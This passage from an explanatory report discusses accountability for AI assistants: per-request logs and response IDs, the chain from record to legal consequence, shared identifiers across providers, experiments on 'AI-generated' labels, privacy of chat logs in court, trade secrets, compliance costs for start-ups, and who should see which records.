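They suggest that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an incident needs further investigation. Riskier uses, such as helping people make financial decisions, could have a longer initial period. The bank's assistant might qualify if it advised customers on their money as well as answering questions about transfers.

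Even complete company logs may lack relevant facts. If an agent uses a person's own browser, for example, the agent's log may not show which permissions the person granted in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to supply these details voluntarily.

People who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the matching logs. If a report to a regulator included response IDs, the regulator could ask for the exact log entries instead of relying on the company to choose the relevant ones.

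## Does disclosure lead to accountability, and what does it cost?

A response ID lets a regulator request an exact log entry, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will request it or act on what it shows. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, uses political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, under which an organisation is accountable to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, if it has to explain its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and it may face consequences. A per-request record helps with the explanation but does little to meet the other conditions.

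### From a record to a consequence

Suppose the bank's customer lost money because of the wrong answer about the transfer. The record would help only if the customer, or someone acting for them, got through four steps:

| Step | What it takes | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the record | A response ID, and a company that kept the entry and will release it | The chat window shows no ID, or the log has expired |
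| Understand it | Someone who can look up what the snapshot name or fallback entry means | No published evaluation uses the same name |
| Have standing to complain | A law, contract or complaints scheme that covers the problem | The customer has no right to challenge this kind of answer |
| Bring about a consequence | A body that can order a refund, a correction or a fine | The loss is too small for anyone to pursue |

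In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), an article on the limits of algorithmic transparency, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and can understand it without having any power to change it. Disclosure often relies on shaming an organisation into action, which only works if the organisation is vulnerable to shame. They recommend examining the whole arrangement of people, companies and software instead of only the algorithm.

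AI companies seem fairly vulnerable to public complaints. In February 2026, OpenAI's developers wrote the code for the Codex notice four days after a complaint from a subscriber who had no legal claim, although the company was already planning notices.

Customers can also win without a detailed record. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the passenger had a screenshot. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The model's version made no difference, because the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. A per-request record would have been more useful to the airline than to the passenger, because the airline might have wanted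 to recover the money from a supplier or find other passengers who had received the same wrong advice.

### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", and Ojewale and colleagues find it in AI supply chains. In one of their imagined cases, a vendor adapts a language model to draft doctors' notes, and a health system connects it to patient records. Months later, staff notice delays in following up abnormal test results. The reviewers need the model version, the prompt templates and the rate at which doctors accepted drafts with few changes, but the vendor's documents, the configuration of the records system and old emails each contain only part of this information.

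The bank has the same difficulty. Its provider knows which model snapshot produced the answer and whether a filter acted. The bank knows its own instructions and what the customer saw. If another company supplies the database of transfer rules, only that company may know which edition of a rule the assistant retrieved. Even if all three companies keep accurate records, each could still blame the other two.

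A shared identifier can link the separate records. The bank's software could create a random ID for each question and send it to both the provider and the database company, and an investigator could then ask each for its entry under that ID. Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers and common event formats for this purpose, and intend them to work even when some organisations supply only part of the history. This is fairly easy technically, since OpenAI already logs an identifier that the caller supplies. But an ID can't restore a deleted entry, make a company hand one over, or establish which company should have caught the mistake.

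Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that accountability most often breaks down between the deployer and the provider. A bank can direct its own staff, but it can only negotiate a contract with its provider, choose another model or rely on regulation. Their framework, LAAF, divides responsibility into four layers: the model and its origins, the application built on it, human review, and governance and redress. Each layer has its own records and a named party who answers for them.

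The framework draws on 12 regulatory and standards documents and 122 studies selected from 4,512 search results. It rates logging as a mature practice but "output-level provenance" as "emerging", with no standard schema. This provenance includes the model version, prompt, retrieved documents and configuration for each answer. The studies cover enforcement and redress least, which suggests that researchers know much more about producing records than about what happens after someone complains.

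LAAF synthesizes other people's work, and its creators do not claim to have validated it. It assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, which isn't true of the bank's assistant. It also treats the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems as having applied since August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus had moved them to December 2027 or later.

### How people respond to labels

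Most people will never read a log, but they may see a label on an image or article. Experiments on "AI-generated" labels offer indirect evidence of how the public might respond to other disclosures, such as a fallback notice.

Some people won't see the label. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that users of Meta's platforms often had to expand a post's description to see its AI label. On TikTok, 58 percent of the AI content in one sample and 41 percent in another had no label. Labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok had similar engagement, but the posts themselves differed, so this comparison doesn't show whether labels affect engagement.

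People who see a label tend to trust the content slightly less. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. About half saw a version that ended with an icon and a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1 percent of the range. It also reduced interest in the policy but had no detectable effect on support for it.

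People can also believe a label without it changing how much the message persuades them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages on 1,601 Americans. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, the messages shifted views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and labels attributing them to AI or to a human expert made no difference. Most participants had believed the labels.

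People use AI labels to judge whether a claim is true, though the labels are a poor guide to that. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and EU to judge 24 social media posts, which paired true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't. But the labels also made them believe fewer true claims with AI images and more false claims with human-made ones. Overall, the groups that saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false.

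Even so, 75.7 percent of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. Many also distrusted them. In the group where every AI image was correctly labeled, 67.3 percent reported noticing unlabeled AI images.

#### What happens to unlabelled content?

If people expect platforms to label AI images, they may assume that an unlabelled image is real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this on 877 German Instagram users in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. Each participant saw twelve posts, six of which had AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of those six images were labelled. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by 0.057, about a fifth as much.

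That rise was statistically significant only for real photographs, where more trust does no harm. For unlabelled AI images, the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Other results conflict. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In *It Works When It Works*, labelled images made later unlabelled AI images seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

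The German figures allow a rough estimate of when partial labelling would backfire. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an AI image's perceived authenticity by 0.091, while exposure to labels raised that of an unlabelled image by 0.019. The harm would therefore outweigh the benefit if there were more than about five unlabelled AI images for each labelled one:

0.091 / 0.019 ≈ 4.8

In its first audit, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 AI posts, or about two unlabelled posts for each labelled one. At that ratio, labelling would still have helped. On Instagram in March 2026, there were six unlabelled posts for each labelled one, and labelling might have done slightly more harm than good. This probably overstates the danger, because 0.019 is an average that includes real photographs. But it suggests that labelling very few AI posts could be worse than labelling none.

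Explaining the labels might not solve the problem. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes a similar effect in news, where warnings on some stories make the others seem more credible even when researchers explain the labelling policy. *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends display tools that separate high-confidence signals from weaker ones, and more research on how people read a mixture of marked and unmarked content.

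### Privacy, and chat logs in court

A log that helps an investigator can also expose the people who used the system. For example, police could search stored conversations for everyone who asked about a particular protest. A company's promise to delete conversations offers limited protection, because a court can override it.

This happened to OpenAI in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted. The order did not cover API customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs under the order ended in September 2025. In November, the court ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld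 that order in January 2026.

The publishers wanted the conversations as evidence of whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The orders helped them hold OpenAI to account but reduced the privacy of many people who had nothing to do with the case.

The usual reply is to store the technical fields separately from the text and delete the text sooner. A log with only model versions, times and random IDs would have revealed far less about ChatGPT's users, but it would have been nearly useless to the publishers, who needed to see what the model wrote. Even technical fields can be revealing, as Chen's routing experiment showed. A new random ID for each request would at least make it harder to link one person's questions.

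Separation still seems worthwhile, because many investigations can start with the technical fields and request the text of only a few conversations. The bank might only need to find and read every answer that a faulty version gave about transfers during one week in March.

### Trade secrets

Providers compete on model size, routing rules and hidden instructions. A detailed record could reveal some of these and help people test a filter's limits.

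This objection is much weaker for the fields that investigators most often need. OpenAI and Anthropic already give customers response IDs, model names and many of the reasons for a refusal, so it is hard to argue that those facts must stay secret. Hidden instructions can stay secret if the record contains only a hash of them.

Some facts need confidential treatment. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) recommends giving different audiences different levels of detail, with some information going only to the government or other trusted groups. It also notes that when developers choose their own formats, readers struggle to tell whether a developer is deliberately hiding a fact or doesn't know it. Schmalbach's redaction codes address this by treating "trade secret" and "not collected" as separate reasons for omitting a fact.

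### The burden on small firms

In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that disclosure laws hurt start-ups most. A large company can assign lawyers and policy staff to a new rule, while a start-up may not have a general counsel and could face different requirements in each of the 50 US states. Perault wrote the article for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but Perault is right that the fixed costs of compliance are harder for small companies to bear.

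The article also raises a constitutional objection. US courts generally let the government require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws that required companies to assess risks to children or report on their content moderation policies, partly because these disclosures involved subjective or contested judgements. Perault expects many proposed AI disclosure rules to fail for similar reasons.

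A per-request record would probably do better under this test than a report on speculative risks. A model name, a time and a response ID are plain facts about a transaction, and software can generate them at little cost. If each record takes two kilobytes, a start-up with a million requests a month would add two gigabytes a month, which costs a few cents a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. The larger costs would be checking that the records are accurate, answering requests for them and keeping up with different laws.

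Perault would instead require developers of base models to publish a short fact sheet for each model, with its release date, knowledge cutoff, supported languages and benchmark results. Start-ups that adapt someone else's model would be exempt. Like a model card, a fact sheet would complement a per-request record but couldn't replace it. Per-request rules could similarly require the provider to create the record and the start-up only to pass it on. Lawmakers can also exempt small providers, as California did by limiting its AI Transparency Act to systems with more than a million monthly users.

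### Box-ticking

A company could return every required field and still ignore complaints. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that documentation is the cheapest way to support accountability and the easiest to mistake for it. Similarly, they say human review can become a formality when reviewers have too much to read. NTIA considers standard, regular disclosure more useful for accountability than whatever a company chooses to publish, but a standard format could make empty compliance look more convincing.

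One remedy is to test whether a company can use its records. A regulator could pick 20 old response IDs at random and ask for the model version, the filter's action and the matching evaluation within a week. If the company had lost one record in ten, the sample would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one missing record. The regulator could also follow a few complaints to see whether any led to a correction. This would cost far more than checking that fields are filled in, but it would show whether anyone could use the records to take the later steps towards a consequence.

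### Who should see what

Most of these objections are about giving everyone the same access. A reasonable division would give each reader enough to do their part:

| Reader | Facts | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Whether AI made the content, which company's system made it, dated changes to models, and total numbers of fallbacks and incidents | None |
| Caller, such as the bank | Requested and actual model, time, response ID, token counts, tool calls, and the category of any filter action | Automatic with each response |
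| Accredited auditor | Redacted fields, samples of full records, and evidence that filters ran | Confidentiality agreement, with conversation text only where necessary |
| Regulator | Full records of an incident, including text and change logs | A legal power, a stated purpose and a date for deletion |
| Court | Records that bear on the dispute | An order limited to those records, with restrictions on who may read them |

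The bank's customer falls between the first two rows. The bank could give them a plain notice of any fallback and a response ID to use in a complaint, without the rest of the technical record. The auditors would themselves need real supervision, given how often TRUSTe awarded its privacy seal without making checks.

US rules for car crash data are a working example of divided access. Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves several seconds of information about a crash, such as speed, braking and seat-belt use. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need that person's consent or a court's authorisation, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic safety research. Investigators and researchers who use those exceptions may not disclose the owner's or lessee's identity. Federal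 regulations also standardise the main data fields and require manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading them is commercially available.

An equivalent rule for AI would give the bank a right to its own records in a published format and let a safety regulator obtain them without the bank's consent. But a car's owner or an investigator can physically reach the recorder inside the car, while the provider's log stays on the provider's servers. A crash also triggers the car's recorder to save a particular few seconds of data. A wrong answer from an assistant triggers nothing similar, so the provider has to record ordinary requests as well, which causes much of the loss of privacy. Ownership is also harder to settle, because the customer, the bank and the provider could each reasonably claim the record of a single chat.
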